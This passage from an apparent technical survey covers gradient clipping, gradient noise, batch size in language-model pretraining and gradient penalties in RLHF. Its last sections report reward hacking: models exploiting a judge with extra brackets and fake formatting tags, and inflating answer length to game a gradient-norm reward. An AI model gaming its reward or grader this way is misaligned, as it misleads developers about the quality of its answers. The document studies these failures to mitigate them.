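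The guarantee on the gap follows from the stability identity. For a loss between 0 and 1, let p be the expected loss on an example that was in the training set, and q the expected loss on the same example after a fresh draw has replaced it. If δ is negligible, privacy implies q ≤ e^ε p. Applied to one minus the loss, it also implies 1 − p ≤ e^ε(1 − q). Together,

gap = q − p ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

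The bound is 0.05 for ε = 0.1 and 0.46 for ε = 1, but more than 0.999 for ε = 8. It holds for any data and any network, without assumptions about convexity or flatness. It can be far above the true gap because it covers the worst possible pair of data sets.

Private training worsens the fit. In a network with a million parameters and batches of 500, noise with a standard deviation of τ/b in each coordinate has a length of about 2τ, twice the maximum length of the clipped average gradient. For a fixed ε, the required noise also grows with the square root of the number of steps. Koloskova and colleagues show that private SGD has the same clipping bias as clipped SGD, in addition to the error from the noise.

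### Dynamic clipping

Wang and Mao designed a clipping rule to keep gradient dispersion low during the phase in which a network memorizes its training labels. The rule stores a reference norm G and starts after a chosen step, or when the average gradient norm in one epoch exceeds that of the previous epoch. If the mini-batch gradient is longer than G, the rule shrinks it to norm 0.1G. Otherwise it leaves the gradient alone and sets G to that gradient's norm. (The main text describes a slightly different rule, which compares the gradient with the one K steps earlier.)

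They tested the rule on the MNIST network and the AlexNet for which they had computed their bound. With 20% of the training and test labels randomized, the MNIST network trained with clipping kept about 80% test accuracy, close to the 82% ceiling calculated earlier. Without clipping, its test accuracy fell as it memorized the labels. The rule greatly narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy and did not slow the early rise in test accuracy.

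The rule brought no significant improvement on clean data. Wang and Mao suggest that memorizing correct labels does no harm. AlexNet's dispersion also fell, rose and fell again on clean CIFAR-10, but its test accuracy did not drop during the rise.

The rule shrinks gradients much more than ordinary clipping does. Once the rule is active, G can only decrease, so it soon approaches the smallest norm seen so far. If mini-batch norms vary between 0.8 and 1.2, nearly every gradient eventually shrinks to about 0.08, which cuts step length by more than 90%. This is close to stopping training when memorization starts. Wang and Mao compared the rule with unclipped training, so their results don't show that clipping does better than early stopping or a sharp cut in the learning rate.

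### Wrong labels

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) prove in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that clipping generally does not limit the damage from mislabeled examples, even though it shrinks the large gradients they often have. For a linear classifier and batches of one, clipping the gradient is the same as replacing the loss with a straight line wherever it is too steep. The new loss still grows without limit as the prediction gets worse, so badly misclassified examples still have gradients of the maximum size that clipping allows.

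Menon and colleagues prove that for any clipping threshold, there are data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly until some labels are randomly flipped. The classifier that minimizes the clipped loss on the flipped labels then does no better than guessing. They assume that all inputs have the same length, so clipping the gradient is equivalent to clipping the derivative of the loss.

Their remedy is to clip only one factor of the gradient. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the label, and its derivative with respect to p is −1/p. They cap the size of this derivative and leave the rest of the gradient alone. For two classes, the gradient with respect to the classifier's score then has the following size:

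| Probability of the label | No clipping | Whole gradient clipped at 0.5 | 1/p capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.099 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.010 |

With the cap on 1/p, training almost ignores a label to which the model assigns very low probability. Menon and colleagues prove that under random label flips, the best classifier for clean data achieves a value of this loss within a constant of the minimum. They also report good results on synthetic and real data with label noise. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) likewise describes clipping at the level of predicted probabilities as a way to bound the gradients of mislabeled examples.

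The cap also weakens the gradients of correctly labeled but difficult examples. With 100 classes, an untrained network gives every label a probability of about 0.01, so a cap of 10 cuts all gradients at the start of training to about a tenth of their uncapped size.

For a similar purpose, *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) clips the scores that the network converts into probabilities, so that cross-entropy cannot exceed a fixed value. On CIFAR-10 with label errors that depended on the image, this raised test accuracy from 68.36% to 86.60%.

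Menon and colleagues' negative result is consistent with Wang and Mao's experiment. The result is a theorem about the minimum of the clipped loss, while the dynamic clipping that Wang and Mao used keeps training from getting close to a minimum.

### Faster and steadier training

The usual reason for clipping is optimization. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why Gradient Clipping Accelerates Training*, replace the assumption of a fixed limit on curvature with

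‖H‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖g‖,

where ‖H‖ is the largest curvature in any direction. The loss may then curve more sharply where the gradient is large. A fixed learning rate has to be small enough for the sharpest region that training might cross, and it stays that small everywhere else. Clipping shortens the steps only where the gradient is large.

"Why Gradient Clipping Accelerates Training" proves that full-batch gradient descent with clipping can be faster than with any fixed learning rate by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose the norm of the Hessian is at most 1 plus the gradient norm (L₀ = L₁ = 1), the loss starts 1 above its minimum, and the goal is a gradient norm of 0.1. Clipped gradient descent then takes at most 2,020 steps. If gradient norms can be as large as 10,000, gradient descent with a fixed learning rate takes at least about 11,500 steps on the worst such problem.

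In their experiments, curvature increased with the gradient norm in a recurrent language model. This model reached its lowest validation loss with clipping, but its training loss also fell fastest, so the gain could come from fitting the training data better. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, curvature increased with the gradient norm only with clipping and a large learning rate. Training was fastest with clipping, but test accuracy only matched that of SGD with momentum.

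#### When the distribution of errors matters

Clipping can also help by filtering out noisy examples. *To Clip or not to Clip* (Marshall, Xiao et al., 2024) analyzes linear regression with many Gaussian inputs, where SGD uses each example once. Clipping multiplies the average progress of a step by a factor μ and the mean squared gradient by a factor ν. Multiplying the learning rate by 1/μ restores the progress and leaves the noise at ν/μ² times its original level, so clipping helps exactly when ν/μ² is less than 1.

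For Gaussian inputs, μ is the probability that a prediction error is too small for clipping to affect it. If the label noise is Gaussian too, clipping errors at one standard deviation gives μ = 0.68 and ν = 0.52, so μ²/ν is 0.90. Marshall and colleagues prove that when both are Gaussian, the ratio is at most 1 at every threshold, so clipping cannot improve on SGD with a well-chosen learning rate.

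The result changes if most labels are exact and a few are far off. Suppose the label noise is 10 or −10 for 20% of examples and zero for the rest, and the model's own errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. Clipping errors at 1 affects all the noisy examples but few of the others. Then μ is 0.76, ν is 0.019 and μ²/ν is about 31, so clipped SGD makes the same progress with about 3% of the noise. In the researchers' simulations with this kind of noise, clipped SGD learned faster and reached a lower population loss.

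SGD never uses an example twice here, so these gains are on new data. But they come from learning more per example and are not evidence that clipping narrows the gap between training and test loss.

A simple case suggests that the gap also depends on the distribution. Suppose a model estimates the mean of a Gaussian with variance σ² from n samples, using the loss ½(w − z)², and trains to convergence with every per-example gradient clipped. The solution is the sample mean plus a correction that depends only on the differences between the samples. For Gaussian data, these differences are independent of the sample mean, so the expected gap is σ²/n at every threshold, and clipping only makes the estimate less accurate. But when the data were zeros and tens, clipping reduced the gap to about an eighth.

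### Which evidence concerns the gap?

Wang and Mao's dynamic rule produced the clearest measured reduction in the generalization gap, on training sets with random labels, but it almost halts training on them. There is stronger evidence that capping the loss or the scores protects against wrong labels, although the published gains are in test accuracy and neither method is gradient clipping in the ordinary sense. Per-example clipping with enough added noise guarantees a small gap on any data, but usually lowers accuracy.

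Evidence that ordinary mini-batch clipping improves generalization on clean data is limited and mixed. Xiong and colleagues report that a threshold of 5, the only one they tested, reduced overfitting for AlexNet on CIFAR-10. Wang and Mao's much stricter clipping rule brought no significant gain with the same kind of network on CIFAR-10. With clipping, ResNet-20 only matched a well-tuned baseline. To tell whether clipping reduces the generalization gap or just improves optimization, an experiment would have to compare clipped and unclipped networks at the same training loss, with the learning rate tuned separately for each.

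## Do these results carry over to large language models?

Most of the experiments so far used image classifiers trained for many passes over a small data set. But developers usually show a large language model each text only about once during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token of a text. That leaves almost no generalization gap for gradient norm or gradient noise to explain.

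### One pass through the data

The model has never seen the texts in a batch before it trains on them. Its parameters are therefore independent of that batch, so the batch loss measured before the update is an unbiased estimate of the population loss. Training loss recorded this way matches the test loss apart from sampling error, regardless of model size.

A small gap does appear if we test the final model on batches it was trained on. By the one-step calculation, an SGD update with learning rate η and batch size b widens the gap on its own batch by about η tr Σ/b. If later steps leave this effect unchanged, the gap after one pass is the same size. With tr Σ = 3.5, η = 0.01 and b = 128, the gap is about 0.0003, and each further pass would add about the same amount.

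Noise could still matter without a gap, by leading SGD to a solution with a lower population loss. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Implicit Bias* (2023) with GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and two image classifiers. They compared batch sizes at equal numbers of steps, once with fresh data throughout and once with repeated passes over a small subset (about 100 million tokens for the language model).

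On the repeated data, large batches were ahead at first but leveled off at a higher test loss than small batches. On fresh data, large batches stayed ahead throughout. For ImageNet, ten passes with randomly altered images stood in for fresh data. The fresh-data result shows that small-batch noise brought no hidden benefit there, but it doesn't show that large batches are more efficient, because they use more data in the same number of steps.

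A second experiment tested whether noise leads to a different solution. Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 and switched to batches of 512 after 60% of the run. The loss dropped quickly and then followed a time-shifted copy of the loss curve from a run that had used large batches from the start. The two models' predictions differed about as much as those of two large-batch runs with different random seeds.

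This fits the theory of implicit regularization. Fresh batches are independent draws from the population, so Smith and colleagues' noise penalty disappears, to the order of approximation they calculated.

Some regularization can still help when there is no gap. Vyas and colleagues found that weight decay could improve results even in a single pass over the training data. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared optimizers rather than batch sizes. Changing the optimizer shifted the validation loss by about the same amount on all the validation text, while changing the source of the training text could alter which parts were relatively hard.

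### When the data repeats

High-quality text is limited, so developers increasingly repeat it, which brings back the generalization gap. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, fixed the total number of training tokens and varied how many were unique. For ordinary ("dense") models, validation loss rose slightly at 8 repetitions and sharply beyond 64. At 512 repetitions, the training loss of an 80-million-parameter model fell below 0.01, which means the model had memorized its data.

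Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, overfitted sooner. Their validation loss rose noticeably at 4 repetitions, and at 32 they did worse than dense models with the same number of active parameters. The effect depended on total parameters, including inactive ones. Larger data sets tolerate more repetition, according to *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025).

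Batch size also matters again. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained three models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters on one billion tokens, tuning the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes separately for each batch size. All three reached their lowest validation loss with batches of about 64 sequences, well below the 512 to 2,048 common in published recipes for models of similar size. The largest model's loss was 2.977 with batches of 64 and 3.124 with batches of 512. Results varied by only a few thousandths across three different samples of the data.

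The loss curves show that slow optimization was only part of the problem. Early on, the run with batches of 512 had a higher training loss than the run with batches of 64 because it had taken fewer steps. Later its training loss was lower than the batch-64 run's, but its validation loss was still higher. Min concludes that small-batch noise "likely" acts as a regularizer.

But more noise did not always help. Training with batches of 16 eventually gave a lower training loss but a higher validation loss than training with batches of 64. Smaller batches also mean more steps per pass over the data, which can fit the training data more closely, so comparing batch sizes alone can't isolate the effect of noise.

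Min tried a more direct test by adding structured noise to large-batch gradients, but the gradients spiked repeatedly and training never became stable. Min also tried other forms of regularization: regrouping the documents into new sequences on every pass, sharing one set of weights between the input and output layers, and applying weight decay to those weights. With these changes, the best batch size for the two smaller models rose from 64 to 128, as one would expect if noise and explicit regularization partly replace each other.

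### The gradient noise scale

In pretraining, gradient noise is mainly used to choose the batch size. The gradient noise scale is

B_noise = tr Σ/‖G‖²,

where G is the population gradient, or the full-batch gradient when the data set is finite. It is the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio from the first section. For the four gradients (3, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), it is 3.5.

McCandlish and co-authors introduced the scale in 2018. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, retrace its derivation, which asks how much one SGD step with batch size B can lower the loss. To second order, a step with learning rate η lowers it on average by

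η‖G‖² − ½η²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B).

With the best η, the decrease is

(largest possible decrease)/(1 + B*/B), where B* = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG).

If the curvature is the same in every direction, the Hessian H cancels and B* equals the noise scale. A step with a batch size equal to the noise scale makes half the progress of a noise-free step. This fraction is 9% at a tenth of that batch size and 91% at ten times that batch size. Doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps below the noise scale, but mostly wastes computation far above it.

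Developers can measure the scale with little extra computation when they split each batch across several processors. Each processor computes the gradient of its own share, and the average of these gradients is the gradient of the whole batch. For a batch of B examples, the expected squared gradient norm is ‖G‖² + tr Σ/B, so measuring it at two batch sizes gives two equations for ‖G‖² and tr Σ. In the example, independent draws give a mean squared norm of 4.5 for single examples and 2.75 for pairs. The difference, 1.75, is half of tr Σ, so tr Σ is 3.5 and ‖G‖² is 1.

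#### The OpenGNS measurements

Aach and colleagues released measurements from 433 training runs of ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, GPT-style language models with 22 million to one billion parameters, and diffusion transformers, which generate images. Most settings were run with only one random seed.

The noise scale grew during training as the loss fell. It reached about a million tokens for the language models, tens of thousands of images for the classifiers, and hundreds of images for the diffusion models. At the same training loss, models of different sizes had similar noise scales, so researchers could use a small model to help choose the batch size for a larger one. Larger models reached higher noise scales mainly because they reached lower losses.

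The noise scale also depends on the training settings. For one language model, changing the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 changed it by almost a factor of ten. Runs with well-tuned learning rates followed similar curves even when their batch sizes differed by a factor of 16.

The noise scale is only an approximate guide to batch size. Aach and colleagues compared it with the critical batch size, which they define as the batch size at which training needs 20% more data to reach a given loss than it does with the smallest batch tested. The noise scale was usually below the critical batch size for the language and diffusion models and above it for the classifiers. One possible reason is that the simple formula ignores differences in curvature between directions.

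Aach and colleagues state that the noise scale gives no direct information about generalization. The one-step calculation shows why. Early in training, the share of a full-batch step's improvement that carries over to new data is 1/(1 + B_noise/n), where n is the number of training examples. This share is 99.9% for a noise scale of one million tokens and a data set of one billion, yet Min's models overfitted a data set of that size after enough passes. The formula holds only before the parameters depend on the training data, so it cannot predict when repeating the data becomes harmful.

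### Why pretraining runs clip gradients

The main reason to clip gradients is to keep training stable. An unusual batch can produce a very large gradient, and one bad update can undo a lot of progress in a long training run. Jha and colleagues describe clipping as a way to limit the effect of any single data point. In the OpenGNS data, twelve language-model runs diverged after sudden jumps in the loss, and all twelve used one of the two highest learning rates.

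With Adam and similar optimizers, clipping matters mostly for occasional, unusually large gradients, because shrinking every gradient by the same factor barely changes the steps these optimizers take. A single large gradient, however, affects the current step and distorts the running averages used to compute later steps.

In a single pass over the data, there is almost no gap between training and test loss for clipping to narrow, so any benefit must come from lowering both. With repeated data, clipping could in principle reduce overfitting. Min clipped gradients at a norm of 1 in every run, so those experiments cannot show whether clipping has this effect.

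### Gradient norm and reward hacking

After pretraining a language model, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, receives a score for each one, and learns to write answers that score higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. For tasks such as mathematics, a program or another language model can check the answer instead.

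All these scores are proxies for what developers want, which the theory calls the true reward. In reward hacking, a model learns to exploit errors in the proxy, so its score rises while its answers get worse. This gap between proxy and true reward can occur even when the model does equally well on training and test prompts, so the bounds on the generalization gap do not cover it.

The usual defense is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the model's distribution over answers moves away from that of the initial model. It keeps the model close to the kind of answers on which the reward model was trained, but it also limits what the model can learn. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead maximize

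J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the expected proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. They use the finite-difference method described earlier.

#### From a flat maximum to an accurate reward

The argument starts from the usual claim that a gradient penalty favors flat optima. Here, a maximum is flat if changing the parameters by any vector of length at most r lowers the expected proxy reward by at most q.

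The next step moves from parameters to answers, which the theory represents as vectors called actions. The model's action is μ + Z, where the network computes the mean μ and Z is Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance. Suppose parameter changes of length at most r can shift μ by a distance D in any direction. Flatness then means that such a shift raises the loss by at most q.

Now assume that the proxy reward is β-smooth in the action. Moving μ a distance D straight downhill lowers the average reward by at least D times its slope, minus ½βD². The slope is therefore at most q/D + ½βD. The average is over the noise Z, and without averaging the slope at μ can be larger by at most βE‖Z‖. The total limit is

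G = q/D + ½βD + βE‖Z‖.

Smoothness also limits how fast the slope can grow away from μ. Call two actions a sharp pair if they are at most δ apart but their proxy rewards differ by more than K. For K/δ > G, at least one action in such a pair must lie farther than (K/δ − G)/β from μ. Hence

probability of a sharp pair ≤ 2P(‖Z‖ > (K/δ − G)/β).

A flatter maximum has a smaller q, which lowers G and tightens this limit. But G never falls below βE‖Z‖, which depends on the model's randomness, not on flatness.

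The last step assumes that the true reward changes slowly, by at most L times the distance between two actions. In the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, people prefer the first of two answers with probability s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is its true reward minus that of the second. For a sharp pair, the true rewards differ by at most Lδ, so this probability is at most s(Lδ) for either answer. The proxy gives one of them a probability above s(K). If K > Lδ, the proxy's expected loss in predicting preferences exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

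2(s(K) − s(Lδ))² · probability of a sharp pair.

With K = 2 and Lδ = 0.5, the two probabilities are 0.88 and 0.62. If 10% of the pairs are sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.013.

These steps do not guarantee that the proxy is accurate. Flatness limits how common sharp pairs are, and sharp pairs imply errors, but the proxy can also be wrong without them. For example, it could give the same high reward to a whole region of bad answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that, with such a proxy, the penalty could even cause reward hacking and the gradient norm could mislead anyone monitoring it.

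The assumptions also fit language models poorly. Text is discrete, and there is no obvious distance between two answers. In mathematics, changing one digit can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so the true reward may not change slowly.

#### Rising gradient norms

In one experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge. Without a penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. The model had learned to add extra brackets and made-up formatting tags that caused the judge to misgrade its answers. The gradient norm rose as this reward hacking began.

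They also trained a summarization model with a KL penalty and periodically replaced the penalty's reference model with the current model. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and then fell. As it fell, the maximum became flatter and the reward model became more accurate on the summaries the model was then writing. With resets, a one-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% under an ordinary KL penalty. These are correlations, since resets change more than the gradient norm.

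#### Gradient penalty against KL penalty

The explicit penalty is a more direct test. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models. AlpacaFarm is a set of general instructions, and its score is the percentage of the trained model's answers that another language model preferred to a reference answer. The GSM8K score is the percentage of test problems the model solved correctly.

| Task and reward | Parameters | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
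|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, fixed rules | 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, fixed rules | 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, model as judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, model as judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

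The gradient penalty did best in every row, and its lead over the KL penalty was largest where the model could fool a judge. It added little time to training. In one setup, it lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per step, while generating answers took about 7.4 seconds.

The comparison on GSM8K is less fair than the one on AlpacaFarm. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strengths of both penalties for AlpacaFarm, but for GSM8K they reused conservative strengths without tuning them. The runs with the gradient penalty also used a higher learning rate. A better-tuned KL penalty might narrow the difference.

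The penalty also helped when fixed rules checked the answers, a setup that is harder to exploit. The rules rewarded correct formatting as well as correct answers, and models trained without the penalty overemphasized formatting. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the penalty raised accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without the penalty and rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with it. Steadier optimization could explain some of these gains even if the proxy did not become more accurate.

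The best evidence for the proposed mechanism comes from a summarization task in which a separate, larger reward model supplied the true preferences. Stronger gradient penalties made the proxy reward model more accurate on the trained model's answers. With a strong gradient penalty, the proxy was more accurate on those answers than on the initial model's answers, which did not happen with the KL penalty or with resets.

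### Small gradient norm as a reward

*Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and bases the reward on the gradient norm itself. The model writes eight answers to a prompt. For each answer, the method computes the gradient of the average negative log-likelihood per token, then gives higher rewards to answers whose gradients have smaller norms. It doesn't need known correct answers or a reward model.

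The raw norm favors long answers. An answer's gradient is an average over its T tokens, much like a mini-batch gradient. Because the model samples these tokens from its own predictions, their gradients average to nearly zero, as in the Fisher penalty. The norm therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T even if the answer is no better. Wen and colleagues measured a norm of about 180 for answers of 250 tokens and about 90 for answers of 1,000.

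Multiplying the norm by √T removes this bias. Without the correction, a three-billion-parameter model engaged in reward hacking: it learned to write ever longer answers, which lowered its gradient norm without solving the problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 0.08%, compared with 81.8% with the correction. A seven-billion-parameter model lost less than one percentage point without the correction.

With the correction, the seven-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 69.8%, compared with 67.1% when it was trained with correct answers. Early in the smaller model's training, answers with the lowest corrected norm in their group were right 70.5% of the time, while those with the highest were right 52.7% of the time. This is probably because a token's gradient is small when the model gives it a high probability, so the reward partly measures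 confidence. The reward would then also favor confident mistakes, and Wen and colleagues warn that models may still find ways to exploit it.
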